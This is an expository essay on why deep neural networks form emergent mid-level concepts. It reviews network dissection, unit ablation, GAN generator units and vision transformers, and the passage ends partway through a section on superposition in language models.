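# Why Deep Neural Networks Form Mid-Level Semantic Concepts, and Why Generalization Proofs Do Not Explain It

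## What a mid-level concept is and what needs explaining

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a scene, through many successive layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and supply the training examples, but they do not choose what the layers in between will respond to. Researchers often find variables inside trained networks that match familiar things that the training data did not label. For instance, a network that learns to name scenes such as "hangar" and "airfield" can develop a unit that responds to airplanes. Computer scientists and philosophers call such variables emergent concepts. They disagree about how common these variables are, why they form, and whether they deserve the word "concept".

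Mathematicians have proved upper bounds on how many mistakes a trained network will make on new data. These bounds don't explain which internal variables the network forms, and we need some separate terms to discuss that.

### Networks, training and error

The basic component of a neural network is the unit, or neuron, which Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, divides into a weighted sum and an activation function. A unit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ outputs σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the weights w and the offset b are adjustable numbers and the activation function σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a unit is a small filter that the network applies at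 every position, so its output is a map with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

A layer's representation of an input is the list of values the layer produces for that input. A researcher can read the list one unit at a time or along a direction, meaning a weighted combination v₁h₁ + … + v_d h_d of the layer's d values. Directions matter because a single unit often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, calls this polysemanticity. A direction can also represent a property that no single unit represents. A feature is any property of the input that a unit or direction represents, whether or not people have a name for it.

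Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The loss depends only on the final output, so it does not specify what a hidden unit should respond to.

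Training error is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on fresh examples from the same source. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on training data, so a network with 1% training error and 6% test error has a gap of about five percentage points.

### What counts as mid-level

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, retells what he calls a well-known story about a network that classifies cats, dogs and cows. Its first layers detect colors and textures, its intermediate layers combine these into eyes, ears and fur, and its last layer combines the parts into animals. The intermediate concepts are emergent in the sense that nobody programmed them in and they do not correspond to the labels. Räz treats the story as a claim that needs checking, and much of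 his review is about how poorly the available methods can check it.

A mid-level concept is a property of the input that a person could name, that lies between the raw input and the trained output, and that the network represents without having been given labels for it. Which concepts count as mid-level depends on the output. Airplanes are mid-level for a network that names scenes. For a network that names objects, "airplane" is one of the labels, so an airplane detector is unsurprising, and the mid-level concepts are parts such as wings and wheels. The boundary between mid-level concepts and low-level features is blurred. Edge detectors also emerge without labels, but they are simple functions of a few neighboring pixels, and engineers designed them by hand long before networks learned them.

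A mid-level concept need not be in the middle of the network. An object detector inside a scene classifier may sit in one of the last hidden layers, close to the output it helps compute. A concept may also be spread across several layers. Räz cites transfer experiments in which Yosinski and colleagues reused parts of one trained network in another and held some layers' weights fixed. Performance was worse when they fixed only some of a series of consecutive intermediate layers than when they fixed all of them, which is indirect evidence that neighboring layers represent features jointly.

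Not everyone requires that a person be able to name the property. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. They allow for concepts that have no natural human description, but note that most research has looked at the nameable ones.

### What needs explaining

We need to explain why networks form reusable intermediate variables, because fitting the training data does not require them. Freiesleben cites the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, and the finding that networks can fit random noise perfectly. A scene classifier could in principle learn a separate set of pixel patterns for each class and share nothing between classes.

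Why do some of the variables match human concepts? Suppose a network has to tell sweaters from shoes. It could rely on the object's shape or on other cues that people use, such as shoelaces. It could also rely on fabric textures that predict "sweater" well but that people ignore, or on accidents of the data set, such as the background. Any of these may give the right answer on test photographs. Freiesleben, who gives this example, speculates that there are probably many more concepts useful for prediction alone that humans do not use than ones that they do. If he is right, we should not expect a match with a human concept by default, so a match needs explaining.

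A further question is why particular concepts appear at particular depths in a network. Räz reports work by Kim and colleagues in which simple classifiers could detect colors and shapes accurately from early layers, but more complex properties only from later ones. Even if we can explain why a network represents wheels, we still need to explain why it represents them after edges and before cars.

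The last puzzle is why separately trained networks form similar variables. Researchers report the same kinds of detectors in many networks, even when the networks start from different random weights. The training objective cannot fix which unit does what, because shuffling the units of a hidden layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged.

All four questions are separate from the question of why test error is low. Batterman and Woodward (2025) make this distinction explicitly in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. They explain why image classifiers succeed on new images by pointing to statistical properties of the images, such as correlations among more than two pixels at a time and patterns that recur at different scales. They add that these properties may be so "complex and gerrymandered" that they cannot be translated into human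 categories. A complete explanation of low test error could therefore leave us understanding a network's internals no better than before. Classical generalization bounds are even less informative about those internals. They depend on the training error, the number of training examples and the capacity of the class of functions that the network can compute, and the hidden layers affect them only through that capacity.

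Räz argues that good generalization does not prove that a network has good concepts. Networks fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate alterations, and in science generally a model can predict well without representing its target adequately. A familiar example, also used by Freiesleben, is a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the test photographs have snow in the same places as the training photographs, the test error will not show that the classifier relies on it.

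### Five candidate explanations

According to the data-structure explanation, concepts emerge because latent variables generate the data, and any good predictor must recover them. For example, photographs of airfields look as they do partly because there are airplanes on airfields. Batterman and Woodward defend a related view about generalization. They infer from it that current networks may fail on data without the structure of natural images, and they say this does happen. To explain concepts, the argument also needs the premise that good prediction requires the nameable variables and not just some statistical trace of them. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) denies this premise for simple classification tasks, where shortcuts make abstract concepts unnecessary. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures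 should converge on them, which can be tested. It would count against the explanation if networks had the same training data and equally low test error but only some of them recovered the variable in question.

Another candidate explanation is task demand, meaning that a concept emerges because one intermediate variable serves many outputs. In Räz's animal example, fur and paws help identify both cats and dogs, so a network gains by computing them once. Horns are positive evidence only for cows. We can test this explanation by keeping the images and changing the labels. If a concept formed just as readily under labels for which it was useless, task demand could not be the reason for it. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) proves that, for data with a certain hierarchical structure, training on coarse labels lets a network learn only the common or easy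 features well.

Many settings of the weights fit the same data, but gradient descent reaches some of them much more often than others. The training-bias explanation is that these may be the ones that contain concepts. *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* (Theodosis, 2021), a set of lecture notes, describes a bias toward simple features, which networks learn first. It is unclear whether this bias favors concepts, since a patch of texture or a snowy background can be simpler to detect than an animal. The explanation predicts that a different method of finding the weights, with the same data, labels and architecture, would produce different internal variables. If equally accurate solutions found by other methods contained the same concepts just as often, gradient descent would not explain why the concepts form.

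The network's built-in structure may also help mid-level concepts form. Depth provides successive stages in which parts can combine into wholes. Convolution makes a wheel detector work anywhere in the image. The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which makes single units special among all the possible directions in activation space. This architecture explanation predicts that removing one of these ingredients will weaken the concepts, shift them to other depths or move them off single units, even where test error stays the same. If removing an ingredient had none of these effects, it would no longer belong in the explanation.

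Unlike the other four explanations, the observer explanation implies that there is less to explain. Researchers search thousands of units for matches with a list of human concepts and report the matches they find. Freiesleben objects that network dissection, an influential method, counted a unit as a concept detector when the region of its strongest activity overlapped the human-outlined region by as little as 4% (the area the regions share divided by the total area they cover). *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns of confirmation bias in users who train a classifier to find a concept in a network and then overconfidently assume that it has captured that concept. If the methods create the appearance of concepts, they should find about as many in an untrained network with random weights as in a trained one. A large difference under the same threshold would count against this explanation.

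These explanations can all be true together, and some depend on others. Batterman and Woodward find it plausible that gradient descent favors functions with low norm, which roughly means smooth ones. They point out that this preference would help only if the data were smooth too, and images mostly are, since brightness changes slowly except at the borders of objects. This dependence also makes the explanations hard to separate. A referee suggested to Batterman and Woodward that any feature of the data that matters for learning could be redescribed as a restriction on the functions the network effectively computes. They dispute this, but the exchange shows why observing a finished network does little to distinguish the explanations. Experiments that change the labels, the training method or the architecture one at a time can distinguish them better.

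### When a network has a concept

All of these predictions assume that researchers can tell a concept from something that merely accompanies it. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, the preprint of his later review, Räz (2022) explains why this is difficult even if having a concept requires only certain abilities and not consciousness. A concept has an extension, the things that fall under it, and a meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Most detection methods use a sample of the extension, such as a set of images, which does not determine the meaning. If a person sees a plane in an outlined region of an image, "a tube with wings" describes that region equally well. Räz connects this with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate. He also notes that a method with a fixed list of candidate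 concepts can only return the best match on its list, even when the right concept is missing.

Brains present the same difficulty. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) discuss cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and an element of texture, so the correlation doesn't show which of these the cell represents. They distinguish three notions of representation. An internal state may carry information about something, it may carry useful information in a form that the rest of the system could use, or the system may actually use that information. Baker and colleagues do not rank these notions, since each suits a different kind of research. But use matters a good deal when explaining why training produces a concept, because an unused variable might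 be only a by-product.

Much of the evidence for mid-level concepts does not show that the network uses them. The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a layer's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probing relies on activity that correlates with the world and reveals little about what that activity does later in the system. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered concepts with high accuracy even though the concepts were irrelevant to the network's task.

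In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for representing a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The third criterion is meant to explain failures. Suppose a language model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar criteria for information and use but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves.

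A practical standard can do without a verdict on that dispute. It has three parts:

- **Selective response.** The unit or direction is active when the concept is present and inactive, or much less active, when it is absent. Many studies ask for no more than this. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives as a common criterion that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify that concept.
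- **Use under ablation.** Switching off the unit or direction damages the outputs that depend on the concept, and damages them more than it damages others. Freiesleben requires this in addition to selective response, and Barez and colleagues likewise build causal relevance into their definition of a feature.
- **Survival on unfamiliar data.** The response follows the concept into images or texts unlike the training set, where its usual companions are missing.

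Unfamiliar data can expose a direction that passes the other tests but stands for a different concept. Freiesleben observes that if basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection, a direction fitted to "basketball" may stand for "orange". The direction would still respond selectively to basketballs in that collection, and removing it would hurt a network that relied on color. A white basketball and an orange traffic cone would reveal the difference. A husky on a lawn would be a similar test.

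When several units carry the same concept, switching off one may change little, so a weak ablation effect does not prove that the network doesn't use the concept. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls a behavior may not be the only place where the network encodes the concept, and may not encode all of it. New images reduce Quine's problem but don't remove it, since they can distinguish "airplane" from "shiny tube" while some third description still fits. Räz advises looking for the same concept with methods that have different weaknesses, and trusting the result more when they agree.

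## Object and part detectors in image networks

The best-known examples of mid-level concepts come from convolutional networks that classify scenes. Scenes are convenient to study because they consist of objects, and people agree on what objects are called. It is less clear which parts of a single object a network should detect. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) point out in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that we have words for the mouth, eyes and nose, but these may not be the parts that matter most for recognizing a face. A bedroom, however, plainly contains a bed, a lamp and walls, so it is easy to tell if units in a scene network respond to them.

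### Objects inside a scene classifier

Zhou and colleagues studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after it was trained on 2.4 million photographs from 205 scene categories. The only labels were scene names, and the network named the scene correctly in 50.0% of test images.

To find out which parts of an image the network needed for classification, the researchers took photographs it classified correctly and deleted one segment at a time. They always deleted the segment whose removal least lowered the score of the correct scene, and they continued until the classification failed. The remaining segments mostly showed objects. The reduced bedroom images still contained the bed in 87% of cases, but a wall in only 28%. Bookstore images kept a bookcase in 96% of cases, and art gallery images kept paintings in 81%.

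This experiment shows that the output depends on objects, but not that any particular unit detects one. Zhou and colleagues therefore found the images that activated each unit most. They covered a small patch of each image, at about 5,000 different positions, and recorded where this changed the unit's activation. The regions that affected activation were much smaller than the network's wiring allows. In the pooling layer after the last convolutional layer, a unit could respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but these regions averaged 72 pixels wide.

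Paid online workers then looked at the 60 strongest regions for each unit, described the common theme in their own words and marked the exceptions. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fit more than 75% of the images. Themes in the early layers were mostly colors and simple elements such as lines, while objects and scenes were more common in the later layers. Among the 256 units of the last pooling layer, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, with a different type of lamp for each unit. Another 115 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues could not say whether those units had learned incompletely or belonged to a parallel representation based on textures or parts.

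To examine why the network formed detectors for some objects and not others, Zhou and colleagues compared the number of units that detected each object with two counts from photographs in which people had outlined every object. The number of units had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object was the single most informative clue. This favors the task-demand explanation over the idea that networks simply learn to detect whatever is common. However, it is a correlation in one network, and an object has to be fairly common before it can identify many scenes.

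### Network dissection

Asking people to describe every unit is slow, and it becomes impractical for large networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the free descriptions with a fixed list of concepts and a numerical score. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, later applied the method in detail to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, after training on 1.8 million photographs from 365 scene classes. Their procedure for a unit u has five steps:

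1. Run images that were not used for training through the network and record the unit's activation a_u(x, p) at every position p of every image x. The unit's map is coarser than the image (14 by 14 in the last layers), so enlarge it by interpolation.
2. Find the threshold t_u that the activation exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all images, and keep the region above it.
3. Use a separate segmentation network to mark where each concept c appears, with s_c(x, p) = 1 inside the concept's region and 0 outside.
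4. Score the overlap between the two regions by intersection over union (IoU).
5. Repeat this for all 1,825 concepts on the list, and label the unit with the concept that scores highest.

The formula for the score is

IoU(u, c) = P[s_c(x, p) = 1 and a_u(x, p) > t_u] / P[s_c(x, p) = 1 or a_u(x, p) > t_u],

where P is the share of all positions in all images that satisfy the condition. The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues don't count a match below 4%. The 2017 version of the method kept the top 0.5% of activations instead of the top 1%, and it used regions that people had outlined instead of a segmentation network.

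In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. Two layers earlier, the counts were 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colors. So object detectors are concentrated at the end of the network, and the number of parts peaks slightly before that. However, Bau and colleagues also counted the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object as parts, so a unit that responds to the top half of a bed is a part detector. With 335 kinds of object, these halves make up most of the 1,452 parts on their list.

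Freiesleben objects to the low threshold and also to the fact that even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30%. With the 1% region of the 2020 procedure, a unit whose activity was unrelated to a concept would score at most 1%, however much of the images the concept covered. The fixed size of the region also limits the score for rare concepts. If airplanes covered 0.1% of all positions, a unit that marked every airplane perfectly would still have to mark nine times as much other area, so its score could not exceed 10%. The segmentation network is also imprecise, with an average IoU of 23.4% on objects. But the 4% threshold is still not demanding, because every unit has 1,825 chances to reach it.

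To check the labels, Bau and colleagues (2017) took AlexNet units that people could interpret and asked raters whether a label described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the labels from dissection and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some of the disagreements illustrate the problem Räz raised, that several descriptions can fit the same images. For example, dissection labeled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

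Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give the number of units of each type in the scene-trained AlexNet, according to the human descriptions:

| What the unit responds to | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
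| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable units, out of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

The trend from colors and textures to objects is clear, but units for parts are rare at every depth, so the table does not show a layer of parts coming before a layer of objects. The two "object" units in the first layer suggest that the method can mislabel units. A unit at that depth responds to a patch less than 20 pixels wide, which is too small to contain most objects. The raters probably named something that the photographs had in common outside that patch.

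### Stricter tests of single units

Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 responds to airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%, although none of the 365 scene labels mentions an airplane. Five of the scene classes involve aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but their photographs don't always show an airplane. Bau and colleagues (2020) also tested the unit on photographs the network had not seen in training, from the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. They classified an image as an airplane if the unit's peak activation exceeded a fixed value. This rule separated the two airplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on everything else, so guessing would give 50%.

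In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures of selectivity to thousands of units, mostly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They concluded instead that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

Their main example is a unit that appears to detect monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, which gives it a precision of 98% by the measure Zhou and colleagues used in 2014. But the collection contains 1,241 images of monarchs. The other 1,182 fall outside the top 60, and 72 of them do not activate the unit at all. A lower threshold would include more monarchs but also many other images.

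To find the best compromise for each unit, Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the share of monarchs above the threshold, plus the share of other images below it, minus one. The best unit in the network, also for monarchs, scored 0.91. Even so, they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not monarchs. (Their own counts imply a maximum of about 98%, which hardly weakens the point.)

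The score can be high despite so many false alarms mainly because monarchs are rare. They make up fewer than one in 500 of the 721,536 images, so even a small error rate on the other images produces far more false alarms than there are monarchs. The airplane unit would look just as bad by this standard. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so if the unit were right about 85.6% of airplanes and 85.6% of everything else, about one in 85 of the images it accepted would carry an airplane label.

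The two groups are therefore describing similar behavior. The airplane unit provides evidence about airplanes that later layers can combine with evidence from other units, but it could not recognize airplanes alone. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is "a terminological point". They also accept that their monarch unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. For explaining why concepts form, the features a unit responds to matter more than whether we call it a detector, because a unit that responds to orange-and-black wing patterns needs a different explanation from one that responds to butterflies.

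Gale and colleagues also tested how easily people interpret the units when shown generated images instead of photographs. They generated images that activate each unit as strongly as possible and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers agreed that they did for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3% of the output units. The figure for the convolutional layer is far below the share of units with a consistent theme in the 2014 study. Part of the reason may be that photographs always show nameable things, so people can find themes in them that they would not find in generated images. This partly supports the observer explanation. But the volunteers had to say no if the images shared only a color, shape or texture, while the 2014 workers could name any of these.

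### Switching units off

To test whether the network uses its units, Bau and colleagues (2020) set the outputs of units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell each scene class from all the others. For "ski resort", the four units whose individual removal reduced accuracy the most were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

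The intact network had a balanced accuracy of 81.4% on ski resorts. Removing those four units together lowered it to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing. The damage was specific to ski resorts, since removing the same 20 units lowered accuracy over all scene classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues instead kept only these 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, although accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. They ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on held-out images, so the result isn't an accident of the images used for the ranking. Ski resorts were typical of the 365 classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

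Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that a person could not see the difference, but the network classified it as a bedroom. The alteration had reduced the activity of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and increased the activity of units for beds, heads and sofas at places where the photograph contained none. Such misrepresentation satisfies Harding's third criterion and helps explain why the network misclassified the photograph.

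Freiesleben finds the ablation evidence less convincing. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts but denies that single units represent them. He points to an earlier ablation study, from 2018, in which removing units lowered accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. He also notes that one ResNet, a deeper type of convolutional network, had up to 37 units that matched "airplane". He thinks removing all 37 would probably do little harm to the network's recognition of airplanes, which would count against the claim that they represent the concept.

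The 2020 results answer part of this objection, because removing 20 units at once left the network almost unable to recognize a class. But Bau and colleagues chose those units for their importance to a scene and only afterwards looked at what they detected. The test Freiesleben has in mind would involve removing every unit that matches a concept and checking whether the network loses the abilities that depend on that concept. If unit 150 and the other airplane units in VGG-16 were removed, the network should get worse at recognizing hangars and runways but not kitchens.

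He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term to the training objective that discouraged units from responding to single classes. Performance did not suffer and sometimes improved. Gale and colleagues describe a related finding by Morcos and colleagues that highly class-selective units were not especially important to their networks. But these studies measured selectivity for the output classes, and an airplane unit in a scene classifier is useful because several scene classes share it. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found that units important to many scene classes matched nameable concepts better than units important to one class or none. Units that match shared objects may therefore matter even if class-selective units are dispensable.

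### Single units and combinations of units

Szegedy and colleagues found that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. The default assumption before 2017 was therefore that, in a space whose axes are a layer's units, nameable concepts lie in most directions and are no more likely to lie along the axes.

Bau and colleagues (2017) tested it by rotating the space. They multiplied the activations f(x) of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet by a random rotation matrix Q. Each coordinate of the new representation Qf(x) is a mixture of all the old units. With only two units, one for airplanes and one for snow, a 45-degree rotation would produce one coordinate proportional to "airplane plus snow" and another proportional to "airplane minus snow". The rotation loses no information, because its inverse Qᵀ restores the original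 values. If g is the rest of the network, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so a network that rotates the layer and then undoes the rotation gives exactly the same outputs.

When Bau and colleagues dissected the rotated layer, they found 80% fewer distinct concepts. Partial rotations also removed concepts, and larger ones removed more. So the match between concepts and single units isn't a by-product of how well the layer separates the scenes. This matters when networks have equal test error but different internal representations.

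The experiment also counts against a simple version of the observer explanation. With the same method, list of concepts and 4% threshold, it found five times as many concepts along the unit axes as along random ones. The count along random axes is a rough estimate of how many matches the method will return for arbitrary directions in a trained network. Using random directions in an untrained network would be a different test.

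The rotation test doesn't show that single units are the best place to look for concepts. A probe trained on the rotated layer could find any direction it could find in the original. Bau and colleagues write that an emergent concept will often align with a combination of several units, and they measured single units only to learn how far the network separates concepts on its own. A weighted combination can fit a concept at least as well as any one of its units, since it can give all the weight to that unit.

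Combinations of units also help when a concept varies in appearance. Each of the six lamp units in the 2014 study responded to one type of lamp, so the six together covered lamps in general better than any single unit did. Combinations are probably even more important for parts of objects. Zhou and colleagues argue that because the parts of an object keep a fixed arrangement, a network could divide the object up in many arbitrary ways and recognize it equally well. For example, a unit for "leg with a bit of seat" would be as useful as a unit for "leg" alone. If a probe finds "leg" in a combination of such units, this shows that the information is available there, but not that the network itself ever combines it.

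### Units in an image generator

Scene labels might be responsible for the object detectors, since the 365 scene names already contain much information about which objects appear together. Bau and colleagues (2020) therefore studied a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained without labels. A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network, which learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the second network can't distinguish from the real ones.

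They dissected a generator with 15 convolutional layers, trained on photographs of kitchens, by comparing the region where each unit was active with the objects in the finished image. The middle layers had the most concepts. Layer5 had 19 units for objects, 41 for parts, 6 for colors and one for a material. The scene classifier, by contrast, had the most object units in its last convolutional layers. This makes sense because a generator runs in the opposite direction, from the contents of the kitchen to the pixels, so its last layers deal with fine detail.

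Ablation is easier to interpret in a generator because its effects are visible in the image. In a generator for church scenes, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Forcing 20 door units to be active added a door if the chosen place was on a building, and the door's size and style suited the building. Doing the same in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. These results are strong evidence that the generator uses these units to produce trees and doors, although each intervention changed 20 units at once and nearly half the tree area remained after the removal. The activity of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, and some images had large windows even though the unit was inactive.

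The generator shows that a network can form object units without human labels. The other explanations remain possible, because the training images still contained many objects and the generator was still a deep convolutional network trained by gradient descent.

### Simple and complex features during training

The results so far describe fully trained networks. Bau and colleagues (2017) also saved copies of AlexNet during training and found that object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of 300,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, the network had by then processed roughly as many images as the training set contains. Units in the last convolutional layer did not become texture detectors before they became object detectors.

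Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), followed features instead of units. They trained a ResNet50, which has about 50 layers, on ImageNet. From its second-to-last layer they extracted 10,000 directions, about five times as many as the layer has units, such that a non-negative combination of these directions approximately reproduces the activations for any image. They then measured the complexity of each feature by how early in the network it becomes readable. If z is the value of the feature and f_ℓ(x) is the output of layer ℓ, the complexity is

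K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(f_ℓ(x) → z),

where the sum runs over the n layers and I measures how much a linear probe can find out about z from that layer. A color that a probe can read everywhere in the network has low complexity. A feature that only becomes readable near the end has high complexity.

The simplest features were lines, watermarks, and colors such as those of sky and grass. The most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs. Many features related to people fell in between, even though ImageNet has no class for people. Animal parts needed more computation than most other features in this network, which agrees with the general picture that mid-level concepts form in later layers.

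Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and the time it took to become readable. After the first pass through the training data, the features that contributed most to the network's decisions were no simpler than the others. By the end of training they were mostly simple, and the average complexity of the most important 1% had fallen. In other words, the network came to compute its most important features at earlier layers, which Fel and colleagues compare to sediment settling.

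The depth at which a concept appears therefore depends partly on how hard the concept is to compute, but also on how much the network relies on it and how long training has lasted. This result also gives some support to the training-bias explanation, since the changes happen while the data, labels and architecture stay the same. However, the complexity measure assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, and Fel and colleagues say that this assumption clearly fails early in training. Some of the apparent early simplification may therefore be existing features becoming easier to read. They also studied only one network.

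### Concepts in vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks that are several years old. Many newer image models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with information from the others. A token can therefore receive information from the whole image in a single layer, whereas a convolutional filter responds only to a limited neighborhood.

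In one recent test, the part detectors seen in convolutional networks mostly did not appear in a vision transformer. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) ties concepts to phrases in advance, then learns which directions in a network's activations match them. In convolutional networks, the regions for a named part fell on that part of the object. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the same kinds of concepts spread over large areas, followed the object's outline or landed on the background. For example, "large ears" covered the whole head, and "cold blooded" covered the surrounding rock. Some concepts that depend on color or texture, such as the yellow peel of a banana, still landed in the right place. A deletion score of 0.02 suggests that removing the concepts barely affected the network's output.

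*CFM* (2026) gives a more favorable picture of a different model, the image half of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The method first pools individual patch tokens over regions of the image that belong together. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, on the pooled tokens. The resulting concepts are localized and often correspond to parts of objects, in large part because of the pooling. CLIP's captions also name many objects and parts, so these concepts formed with more help from language than the airplane unit did.

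The two results come from different models, training data and methods, so they do not contradict each other. The regions in ViT-B/16 may be scattered because attention moves information between patches. A token for a patch of rock may carry information about the animal next to it, so a token's position is a less reliable guide to what it represents than the position of activity in a convolutional map. The network could then represent ears without marking where they are, and a method that scores concepts by location would miss this. For now, the evidence that image networks form localized part detectors is much stronger for convolutional networks than for transformers.

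### From observation to cause

In *Throwing light on black boxes*, the philosopher López-Rubio draws a strong form of the data-structure explanation directly from the dissection results. He argues that nobody gave the scene classifiers or the generators any information about chairs or trees, so the networks must have learned these categories by themselves, and the categories must therefore be intrinsic to the image data.

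The premise is mostly right, and the generator results remove the worry that scene labels supplied the categories indirectly. But the conclusion does not follow, because what a network forms depends on the network as well as the data. López-Rubio himself cites a finding that other architectures learn to recognize or generate scenes without forming high-level categories. If that is so, the images alone do not produce the categories. Dissection also could only identify categories on its list of human concepts.

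All five candidate explanations are compatible with the existence of the airplane unit, and most of them also predict that the network uses it. Switching the unit off can show how it contributes to recognizing a hangar, but not what the network would have learned instead if the same photographs had different labels.

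## Intermediate concepts in language models and game-playing networks

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Most language models are transformers. At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and blocks of ordinary units process each position separately. At the first layer, the residual stream contains little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the network turns the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

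It is harder to say which concepts count as mid-level in a language model than in an image network. Nobody labeled the airplanes in the scene photographs, but a language model must often predict the word "Texas", so we should expect it to represent Texas. We learn more when a model uses the concept of Texas to answer a question and the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Concepts that ordinary text rarely names, such as "plural subject", are also informative.

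Language models allow a more specific test than ablation. Researchers can replace one concept with another and check whether the model's answer changes to the one that fits the replacement. They first have to find the concepts, which usually don't correspond to single units.

### Superposition

Most units in a language model are polysemantic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, the activations x of a layer with n units are a sum

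x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m,

where each f is the direction of one feature, each a is that feature's strength (zero or positive), and m is much larger than n. For any given text, most of the strengths are zero. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

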